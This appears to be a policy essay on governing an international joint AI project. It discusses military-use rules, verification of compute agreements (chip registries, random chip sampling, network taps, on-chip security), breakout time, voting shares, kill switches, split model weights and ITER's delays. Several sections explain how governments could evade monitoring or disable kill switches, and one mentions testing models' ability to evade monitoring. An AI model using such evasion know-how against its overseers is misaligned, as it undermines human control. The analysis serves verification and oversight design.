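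Choosing which defenders get early access would be the hardest decision for a joint project. The US National Security Agency protects American classified systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones. Giving the agency early access would help an attacker, but refusing would leave some very sensitive networks less well protected. The project could offer to search the agency's systems under supervision, but the agency would then have to reveal its weaknesses to an international body. A better compromise might be to report every flaw in widely used software to its maintainer immediately and give no government advance notice. Governments that keep flaws secret for espionage would probably resist this.

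### Rules on capability and rules on use

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military forms look almost the same, and both are so widespread that an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose economic and military secrets. Nuclear power was easier to control because an inspector in a power station learned little about a country's armed forces.

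Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make conversion faster as well. An operator could turn crop-monitoring drones into a reconnaissance or strike force, perhaps within hours, and a crewless cargo ship could carry missiles without looking any different. Forces in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. The problem is more severe for a general-purpose model, because an officer can put it to military use without converting it, just by asking it a different question. If the project makes the model better at planning, programming or engineering, the model also gets better at the military versions of those tasks.

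This is a strong argument against rules that allow peaceful capabilities and forbid military ones, but a weaker one against rules on who may use a model and for what. Vaynman and Volpe themselves think governments can create differences between military and civilian uses that the technology itself lacks. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian rockets stayed above ground. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI recognisable too, by requiring watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks.

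The missile example offers only limited encouragement. Governments put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the visible difference was a side effect. Isolated networks might spread in a similar way, since armies already want them for security. A watermark gives an army no such benefit, so a government that wanted to cheat would leave it out. The cartel would make military AI easier to identify but would not prevent it. Its main use to a joint project would be to help it recognise military systems and refuse to supply them.

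The aftermath of India's test gives better support for rules on use. The suppliers never found a way to tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb, so they demanded a promise that covered both. A joint project could likewise forbid acts such as breaking into a computer without its owner's permission, selecting people as targets or controlling a weapon, whatever the user's reason. This would avoid many arguments about whether an operation was defensive.

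Such rules would not cover every military use of AI. The ban on nuclear explosives affected buyers little, because few of them needed explosives for civilian work such as digging canals. A ban on every AI task that helps an army would also cover logistics, translation and the analysis of satellite images, which are useful to almost everyone. The project would have to allow these uses or decide which customers could have them, which brings back the problem of disguised users. It could also enforce its rules only on models it ran itself.

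### Members' armed forces

A project could keep members' armed forces from openly using its models by refusing to serve defence ministries and their contractors, and by putting the same ban in every licence. Keeping them from benefiting indirectly would be much harder. Under Forethought's plan, companies such as Anthropic would build the models. Vaynman and Volpe mention Anthropic's November 2024 announcement that it had put its Claude model in a top-secret environment to help the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluate risks. That work was protective, but it shows that a contractor for a peaceful project may also work for the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Engineers who moved from one job to the other would take what they had learned with them.

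A member could also use the project's models in its hospitals and tax offices, freeing its own chips for the army. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with a similar problem in 1992 by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. For the same protection, an AI project would have to inspect its members' national AI programmes, including military ones. Governments would be much less willing to accept these inspections than a ban on military customers.

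The published proposals do not go nearly so far. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on members' armed forces. It contains only a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and a general aim of preventing "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI. Enforcing the agreement would take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent, so it could block any penalty for its own army. Bengio's network would rule out only military dominance, and in the later blueprint for middle powers, military strength is a benefit of joining. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access in return for limits on military AI, which is closer to a peaceful-use condition.

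Members would have a selfish reason to keep their armies out of the project. Data centres that served both hospitals and air forces would be tempting targets in a war, and under most plans they would hold a large part of every member's AI. In early 2026 a Hezbollah missile hit a commercial satellite station in Israel owned by a Luxembourg company. Parsonson reports that Hezbollah had described the station as an Israeli army communications facility.

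This may not be enough when governments feel threatened. ESA's members fear Russia and doubt that they can rely on the United States, and they chose to read their clause broadly. Many German universities and research institutions have adopted "civil clauses", voluntary promises to do only civilian and peaceful work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) reports that the European Commission and some governments now question whether the clauses are still useful.

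A coalition of democracies would probably behave like ESA, because its members would face many of the same threats and few would object if the others relaxed the ban on military use. The United States and China would have more reason to object to each other's military use, so a ban might last longer in a project that included both. But neither would rely on the ban unless it could check whether the other was complying.

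## Can compliance be verified?

A government that has agreed to build powerful AI only through a joint project could cheat in three ways. It could train a model on secret chips, run undeclared work on declared chips, or take a model inside the project past a limit the members had agreed on. Inspectors need to be good at catching all three, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the one they are worst at catching.

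Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that declared computing took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there were no hidden chips. If all four checks succeed, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale, unless a cheater split one violation between hidden and declared chips. Baker and colleagues would guard against this by setting a stricter limit for each check than for the agreement as a whole. They conclude that inspectors could eventually verify compliance using six largely independent kinds of evidence, though engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

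This claim applies only to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. To check anything smaller, inspectors would have to enter ordinary offices and perhaps people's homes.

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and chip registries | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Sellers have records, but there is no international registry |
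| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres | Little that outsiders cannot already see | Available |
| On-site inspection | Missing, moved or altered chips | The size and layout of a site | Possible at once, given access |
| Re-running part of a recorded computation | False accounts of how a model was trained | Data and methods, unless the check runs on sealed machines | Research |
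| Network taps and power sensors | Undeclared work on declared chips | Very little if the design works | Designs and early tools |
| On-chip security features | Undeclared or forbidden work | Very little if the chip is secure | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough people know about | Possibly much that has nothing to do with AI | Available, with uncertain results |

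### Counting and finding the chips

Inspectors would start by establishing how many chips exist. Factory records show how many a manufacturer made, and sales records show who bought them. A registry would list each chip by serial number and record every later transfer, so inspectors could compare the list with the chips in a building. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and the customer records of the chip designer Nvidia and manufacturer TSMC would lead to most of the others.

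If the world had ten million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, several times as many as a frontier training run needs. They would presumably belong to many different owners, and a secret project would have to take control of them without anyone noticing. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project could divert 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, but even that would be equivalent to 50,000 of the ten million chips.

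A chip registry reveals less than most other verification methods, since it contains no model weights or training techniques. But an enemy could use it to choose bombing targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Records are least reliable when a government controls its own chip factories and can understate their output. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US Commerce Department to track sales of American chips. This would help locate American chips abroad, but inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories to count Chinese chips.

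Satellite images and electricity data can reveal a large data centre missing from the registry, and a country can use them without anyone's permission. The biggest sites use as much electricity as a power station produces. But many other things use electricity, and a satellite image does not show what a data centre's chips are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six kinds of evidence.

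Physical inspection requires the least new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors with access to data centres could immediately count chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes them. A more technical approach would have chips prove their location remotely, which would require fewer visits but more trust in the chips.

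Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by examining a random sample of a country's chips. Suppose a fraction *q* of the chips took part in the run, and each kept evidence of it. If inspectors examine *n* chips, the chance that they miss all those involved is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, they need to examine about 2.3/*q* chips.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a fuller version of this formula to estimate how many inspectors would be needed. It assumes ten million chips worldwide, each about three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Owners who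 did not want foreigners in their data centres could remove any storage that held secrets and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

The calculation depends on the registry, because inspectors can't draw a random sample from chips they don't know about. It also assumes that the chips keep evidence of what they have done.

### Checking what the chips did

To produce this evidence, Shavit's design would have a chip's built-in software save a copy, at random moments, of the part of the model the chip was working on. The software would also compute a hash, a short code that matches only that copy and doesn't reveal what is in it. The owner would keep the copy, and the inspectors would get the hash. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

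The owner would also keep a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and saved intermediate versions of the model. If the transcript is genuine, repeating the training from one saved version should produce the next, along with the codes that the chips recorded. Inspectors would repeat only parts of the run, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original training. Once satisfied that the transcript was genuine, they could use it to find out how much compute the run had used, or whether the data included examples of cyberattacks.

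This approach has several problems. The same training can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 there was no straightforward way to distinguish it from training. Shavit therefore proposed exempting some chips at first and pressing owners to submit more over time. Manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

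Newer designs try to avoid relying on the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, would put simple devices called network taps on the cables between them. The taps would record the traffic and give the inspectors only hashes of it. Later, the inspectors could choose some hashes at random and require the owner to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the same site. These computers would check the data and release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on, such as "pass" or "fail", so the confidential data would never leave the building.

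The draft's goal is a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres in weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the hardware's cost and ideally less than a hundredth. Nobody has built this system. The draft also assumes that guards and cameras would always be needed, because no seal is certain to stop a capable government from tampering with equipment.

Power meters and similar sensors can provide a separate check. They show roughly how hard the chips worked, and inspectors can compare this with the work the owner declared. If the declared work would have kept the chips busy for only half the time that the meters show, the owner has to explain the rest. Sensors reveal little confidential information, but they are imprecise, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

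In principle, chips could do most of the verification themselves. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a log of everything the chip does. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's part, so an inspector could test a secret model with secret questions. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

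Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions. Chinese inspectors would also have little reason to trust security features designed in California, and American inspectors would have little reason to trust Huawei's. Chips that can block forbidden work would give whoever holds the keys great power over everyone who uses the chips. Baker and colleagues want any use of such controls to require approval from several parties.

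### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. A government can protect and reward whistleblowers, inspectors can interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages. These methods need no new hardware and can catch any kind of cheating, including kinds that the designers of a network tap did not think of.

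Nobody knows how well these methods would work. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A project with thousands of engineers would struggle to keep its secret, but a government might find fifty people who would keep it. Intelligence also makes poor public evidence, because an agency that explains how it knows something may lose its source. Inspectors might be tempted to use better lie detectors, which a repressive government could use against its critics.

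Using several methods together would catch more violations. If each of three methods missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one violation in eight. But their failures may be related, because a government that controls the building, the guards and the electricity supply might be able to deceive cameras, meters and taps at the same time. That control would not help it silence an engineer who had left the country, so human sources are a valuable addition even though they are unreliable on their own.

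Estimates of when a full system could be ready are fairly similar. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. Its author has recommended grants to groups building the technology, so he knows the field but also has a stake in its success. Amodo, which develops such tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that companies and governments still need to decide which claims they most want to check. Some tools can check many rules but others only one, so engineers may build the wrong ones while negotiators are still deciding.

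### How many chips a secret project needs

Nearly all of these methods work better against large projects than small ones, so the size of a dangerous project matters as much as the quality of the inspections.

A chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second does about 3.5×10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, and a run ten times larger would need about 290,000. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a similar estimate from Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, who thought the larger run would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more.

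But developers keep finding better algorithms and training methods, so a given capability needs fewer operations over time. Epoch AI measures this by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with the compute that went into them, and attributes the improvement that more compute doesn't explain to better software. With this method, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to the example.

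| | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Time needed with 29,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 100 days |
| After one year | 1.7×10²⁵ | 4,800 | 17 days |
| After two years | 2.8×10²⁴ | 800 | 3 days |

At the start, the project is a large industrial site. Its 29,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Two years later, its 800 chips draw about one megawatt, which would not stand out in an industrial district. That is also fewer than the thousands of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their system.

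The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the necessary compute falls by two-thirds each year, which would leave the secret project needing about 3,200 chips after two years instead of 800. The gains may also be smaller for a small project. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. An average measured at the frontier would then overstate the gains for a project with a few hundred chips. The runs in the table are all fairly large, so this correction is probably small for the first two years.

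The secret project would also have to know the better methods. Discovering them takes many experiments, which may use much more compute than the final training run. A project that could steal or read about the methods would not need most of that compute. This makes it riskier for Plan A to require companies to publish their research.

### Compute thresholds after Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the figure in early December. On the assumptions above, 29,000 chips could have trained any of those models in 100 days.

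The disclosure makes some of the proposed limits look far too high. Forethought's Intelsat plan would let anyone outside the project use up to 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, so a rival with Anthropic's methods could have trained them without breaking the agreement. MAGIC and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty both set their ceilings at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would forbid a 10²⁶ run in 2026. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, developers could match that run's capability under the ceiling in just over two and a half years.

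backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A assumes that unmonitored chips will not become dangerous for some time, and the writer suspected that the time had nearly run out. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that even with the latest methods, it would still take about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5. A third user drew the more limited conclusion that secret projects are easier than Plan A's authors thought, so the pause could not last as long.

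The limited conclusion is the most convincing. A site with 29,000 chips is still large, and the registry, satellites and informants would each have a reasonable chance of finding it. The disclosure mainly shortens the time for which that will be true. A ten-year agreement like Plan A's needs some way to deal with the years after detection becomes harder.

The simplest option is to lower the threshold regularly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone meant the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes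 Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

A tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress at a rate of sixfold a year, so governments would have to keep cutting. Each cut would also make inspection more expensive. By Shavit's formula, catching a run that uses a sixth of the compute takes about six times as many inspections. If the number and speed of the chips stayed the same, the number of inspectors needed would rise from 232 to about 1,400 after a year and 8,400 after two. The rules would also cover more university laboratories and small companies, most of which would be doing nothing dangerous.

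Limits on research would slow the fall in the number of chips a secret project needs. If efficiency doubled each year instead of improving sixfold, the project in the example would still need about 7,200 chips after two years, and more than five years would pass before it needed only 800. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting experiments that use a lot of compute. Davidson's point about scale makes this more promising, since researchers may need large clusters to learn which ideas work at scale, and inspectors would already be watching those clusters. But the limit would not cover ideas that researchers can test on a few chips. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs get no larger.

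Governments could also limit the total number of chips. A cap on production would stop hidden stocks from growing and make it hard for a secret project to replace broken chips, but better algorithms would still make every hidden chip more useful. Limiting the total also gives a cheater more to gain. A hidden cluster of 50,000 chips is a minor threat while the monitored data centres have ten million, but it might be the most powerful in the world if governments dismantled nearly all of those ten million.

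Baker and colleagues doubt that any of this could hold back a given capability for ever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that people have time to understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. This limited aim is more believable than permanent control. A joint project would also need to spend on resilience, because it would eventually lose its monopoly on each capability it developed.

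### Breakout time

An agreement is safe only if its members can detect and respond to a breach within the breakout time, which is how long a cheating or departing member needs to gain a dangerous advantage.

In Shavit's example, inspectors aim to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. That might be soon enough to punish a company, but a government would already have its model and could have copied it. Shavit notes that inspectors could look for smaller runs to catch a large one before it finished. They might have little time to do so, since the last column of the table shows that a cluster that needed 100 days at the start needs only three after two years. Monthly inspections could not catch such a run in progress, so the agreement would need continuous monitoring through network taps or the chips themselves.

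The danger is greater if a member expels the inspectors from a large declared site. With 300,000 chips, it could finish the original 10²⁶ run in about ten days. After two years of progress, it could do so in about six and a half hours. These figures are too pessimistic, because they assume that the work divides perfectly among all the chips and the government has its code and data ready. Even if the run took ten times as long, sanctions would usually be too slow. The response would have to be already in place, such as Plan A's chips that stop working without regular messages from the rival.

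A member that already holds the project's weights doesn't need to train anything, so keeping the weights divided or encrypted would lengthen breakout time more than a better count of chips would. Limiting the number of chips at each site would also help, as long as the owner could not quickly connect several sites.

### Limits inside the project

Inside an approved laboratory, the inspectors know where the chips are and what they are training. The harder question is which number to check.

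In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. A laboratory would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

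This stage can make a very large difference to capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, so the rule would have failed to control capability even if inspectors had verified every figure perfectly.

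Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. Capability tests are a better measure of what a model can do than loss or compute, but inspectors can run them only on models they can access. A project could therefore test its own models this way but would still need compute limits to find other people's models.

Anthropic has started to publish some of the figures an inspector would want. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures could be especially useful in a joint project, because a secret effort to automate research would take chips away from other work. Anthropic has promised inside access to outside evaluators, who are also meant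 to monitor these figures.

Without such access, outsiders have to take a company's word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone could confirm that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or would see the training begin. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, but it exempted safety research and decides for itself which research qualifies. The post says the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had also mentioned it in a legal filing to investors. The filing is reasonable evidence for investors but much weaker evidence for a foreign government.

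An outside review in autumn 2026 shows what better access can achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But before the review was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what readers could and could not see, and adds that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

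McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but he said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Both reasons would apply much more strongly to an inspector from a rival country. Anthropic trusted METR, a friendly reviewer from the same part of California, to see the evidence. A Chinese inspector at an American company would be the kind of reader Anthropic wanted to hide it from.

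A joint project would have an advantage in verification because its members would own the secrets together. Their scientists could work in the laboratory every day and would notice things that a visiting inspector would miss. This would help only with checking the project's own work. Members would still have to search one another's territory for hidden chips, and countries outside the project would know no more about it than they now know about a company.

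### Dealing with false alarms

A monitoring system that checks millions of tasks a day will produce errors. If it checks five million and one check in a million gives a false mismatch, it will raise five false alarms a day. An alarm could come from a faulty chip, a bug in the checking software or an attempt to cheat, and inspectors can't tell which from the alarm alone. If they treat every alarm as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they get used to dismissing alarms, a cheater can pass off a violation as a malfunction. The system overview recommends long testing before an agreement starts, so that both sides know which errors to expect.

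Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly serious responses. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring of one site. After that, they could require the site's owner to switch off the chips temporarily, or impose a partial penalty. They would also have to find out whether a company had cheated on its own or with its government's help. One clue would be whether the government had reported the violation before the inspectors found it.

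The members would need to decide in advance who may order each of these steps. Otherwise, a government under suspicion would have a strong incentive to dispute who has that authority, and with a breakout time of days or weeks, it could finish training before the dispute was settled.

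## Who would control the project, and could they run it well?

Whoever had enough votes on a joint project's board could order a shutdown, punish a cheating member or refuse to do either. Whether shared control would prevent dictatorship therefore depends heavily on the voting rules. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI has the most detailed rules of any published plan, but they protect smaller members less than its summary suggests.

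### The arithmetic of the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their share of ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

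Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), according to Forethought's summary. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values the AI may be trained to follow, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

The two-thirds rule restrains the United States only if enough of the other equity carries votes. If all of it did, the United States, with 52 per cent, would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders have 15, so it would need nearly all their votes or some from outside the group. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could then reach two-thirds without any allies. The same is true at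 the start, before the project has sold any of the 23 per cent.

It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote. The plan gives board seats to countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment, but countries in good standing would receive their equity without investing.

| Who votes besides the founders | Points that carry votes | American share | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
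|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing, and countries that buy all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Only countries that buy all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Only countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Other countries need to buy only slightly more than one point to bring the United States below two-thirds if countries in good standing vote, but more than 11 of the 23 points if those countries don't vote.

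When the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes, only the founders' rule gives its allies a say. The United States would need five of them to agree to a major decision, and any four founders could block one. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits this rule. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share, even for amendments, so the United States might be able to rewrite the whole agreement alone. This may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the plan as closer to a work in progress than its usual publications. Negotiators could easily restore the founders' rule, but they would also have to apply it to amendments.

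Another gap is that the treaty's list of major decisions does not include stopping or slowing development, so the American majority would decide on a pause as an ordinary matter. The United States could refuse a pause that every other member wanted, even though the chance to slow down is one of the plan's main reasons for having a monopoly. It would be safer to make stopping easier than continuing. The treaty could, for example, let any four founders order a pause of a month or two, while still requiring six to approve deployment.

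### How the original Intelsat shared power

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired the plan, had a better rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with about 60 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members, so the United States could not make them alone, however large its share.

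The rule also limited deadlock. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary. Its replacement took effect in 1973 and allowed no governor to cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, with any excess shared equally among the others. Under the text published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, a substantive decision that was not unanimous needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40 per cent could block the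 first route but not the second. By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and the American investment share had fallen to 19 per cent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant founder can agree to share power and later give up more of it peacefully. But the United States had already made the early choices it cared about most, such as the type of satellite, and it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway.

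Forethought's draft treaty copies the idea of a temporary agreement. Members would settle the permanent terms no later than five years after the project developed AGI or 2045, whichever came first. Five years after AGI could be far too late, because if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, a country that controlled the superintelligence would not need to bargain with the others. The smaller founders should therefore insist on permanent terms before AGI arrives.

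### Kill switches and split weights

The plan has two technical safeguards against a founding country trying to take the project for itself. The leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The draft treaty divides the data centres between countries but includes neither safeguard.

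Shamir's secret sharing is a well-established way to split a secret like this. The project would encrypt the weights with a single key, then choose a degree-five polynomial whose curve crosses the vertical axis at the number that serves as the key. Any six points on the curve determine it, and each founder would receive a different one. Six founders could together reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their five points.

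Encryption protects the model's weights much better in storage than in use. Chips need the decrypted weights to answer a request, and they change the weights continually during training. A government that controlled the building could try to copy the weights while they were decrypted. Confidential Computing would make copying harder, but its current versions would probably not stop a determined government.

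A host government could also try to disable the kill switches. If a switch worked by sending a command to stop, soldiers could cut the cable that carried it. Plan A's chips would stop if they no longer received regular messages from outside, so cutting the cable would shut them down. But with enough time, engineers inside the building might replace the parts that check for the messages.

Even if the safeguards worked, a host that seized half the chips could train a new model. A run that took the whole project 100 days would take about 200 days on half its chips. The safeguards would therefore give the other founders months to respond but would not defeat the seizure. If the United States were the host, the other eight founders would still have eight parts of the key, two more than they needed. They could run the existing model on their own half of the data centres while the United States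 was still training a replacement. That would be a deterrent, provided they kept a copy of the encrypted weights and had engineers who could operate the model.

A kill switch could be triggered by mistake or by a hacker. If each founder's switch had a 1 per cent chance of this per year, nine independent switches would give a chance of 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent, of at least one false shutdown a year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut the chance to well below 1 per cent, but it would also make it harder for the smaller founders to stop a seizure quickly.

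The plan's author suspects in a footnote that the United States would not accept every founder having a kill switch. In a weaker version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States could then keep its chips running whatever its allies did.

### Speed and cost

Forethought uses Intelsat to show that a joint body can start quickly. The United States passed the law that led to Intelsat in August 1962 and signed the interim agreement with its partners two years later. The first satellite launched in April 1965, and Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. But the United States already had the technology, and the American company Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreement was made. There were also few negotiators. They postponed the hardest questions, and the permanent agreement took from 1969 to 1973.

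The fusion experiment ITER has a much worse record. Europe pays 45.6 per cent of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When construction began in 2010, the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, was planned for 2018. The members later moved this date to 2025. Under the plan they adopted in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the reactor will begin using its intended fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, in 2039, Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* adds that the project's end has moved from 2042 to 2059.

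ITER's cost has risen from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion, according to TechSpot, and the new plan would add another $5 billion. The real total is uncertain because members mostly contribute components instead of money, and each member values its own. In 2014 American officials estimated that their 9.1 per cent share would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). If every percentage point cost the same, the whole project would cost between $43 billion and $71 billion.

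International management did not cause all of this. Engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe because of cracks, and found gaps of up to two centimetres where sections of the reactor vessel were meant to meet. A national project to build the first machine of its kind could have had similar defects. But ITER's members made the work harder by dividing it among themselves. Europe is making five of the vessel's nine sections and South Korea four, so two sets of manufacturers have to produce parts that fit together almost perfectly.

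ITER's members also shared out jobs. Japan got to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor. The second director-general, Osamu Motojima, said that nationality had sometimes kept him from appointing the best-qualified people. The chairman of ITER's council replied that Motojima had the necessary power but had not always resisted political pressure. Outside reviewers warned in 2013 that the project "could drift out of control". In *Pull together for fusion*, a later director-general wrote that ITER's main problem had been the lack of a clearly defined authority over the entire project.

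ITER's management has improved since then. In July 2026, assembly of the reactor's core was almost six months ahead of the revised plan, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and in November workers installed the seventh of nine modules (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)). The United States, China and Russia have remained members. But delays as long as ITER's would leave a frontier AI laboratory far behind its rivals.

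An AI project could avoid some of ITER's problems by asking its members for money rather than contributions in kind. Forethought would accept such contributions, as would Abecassis and colleagues, but a laboratory that had to combine several members' chips and software might spend much of its time making them work together.

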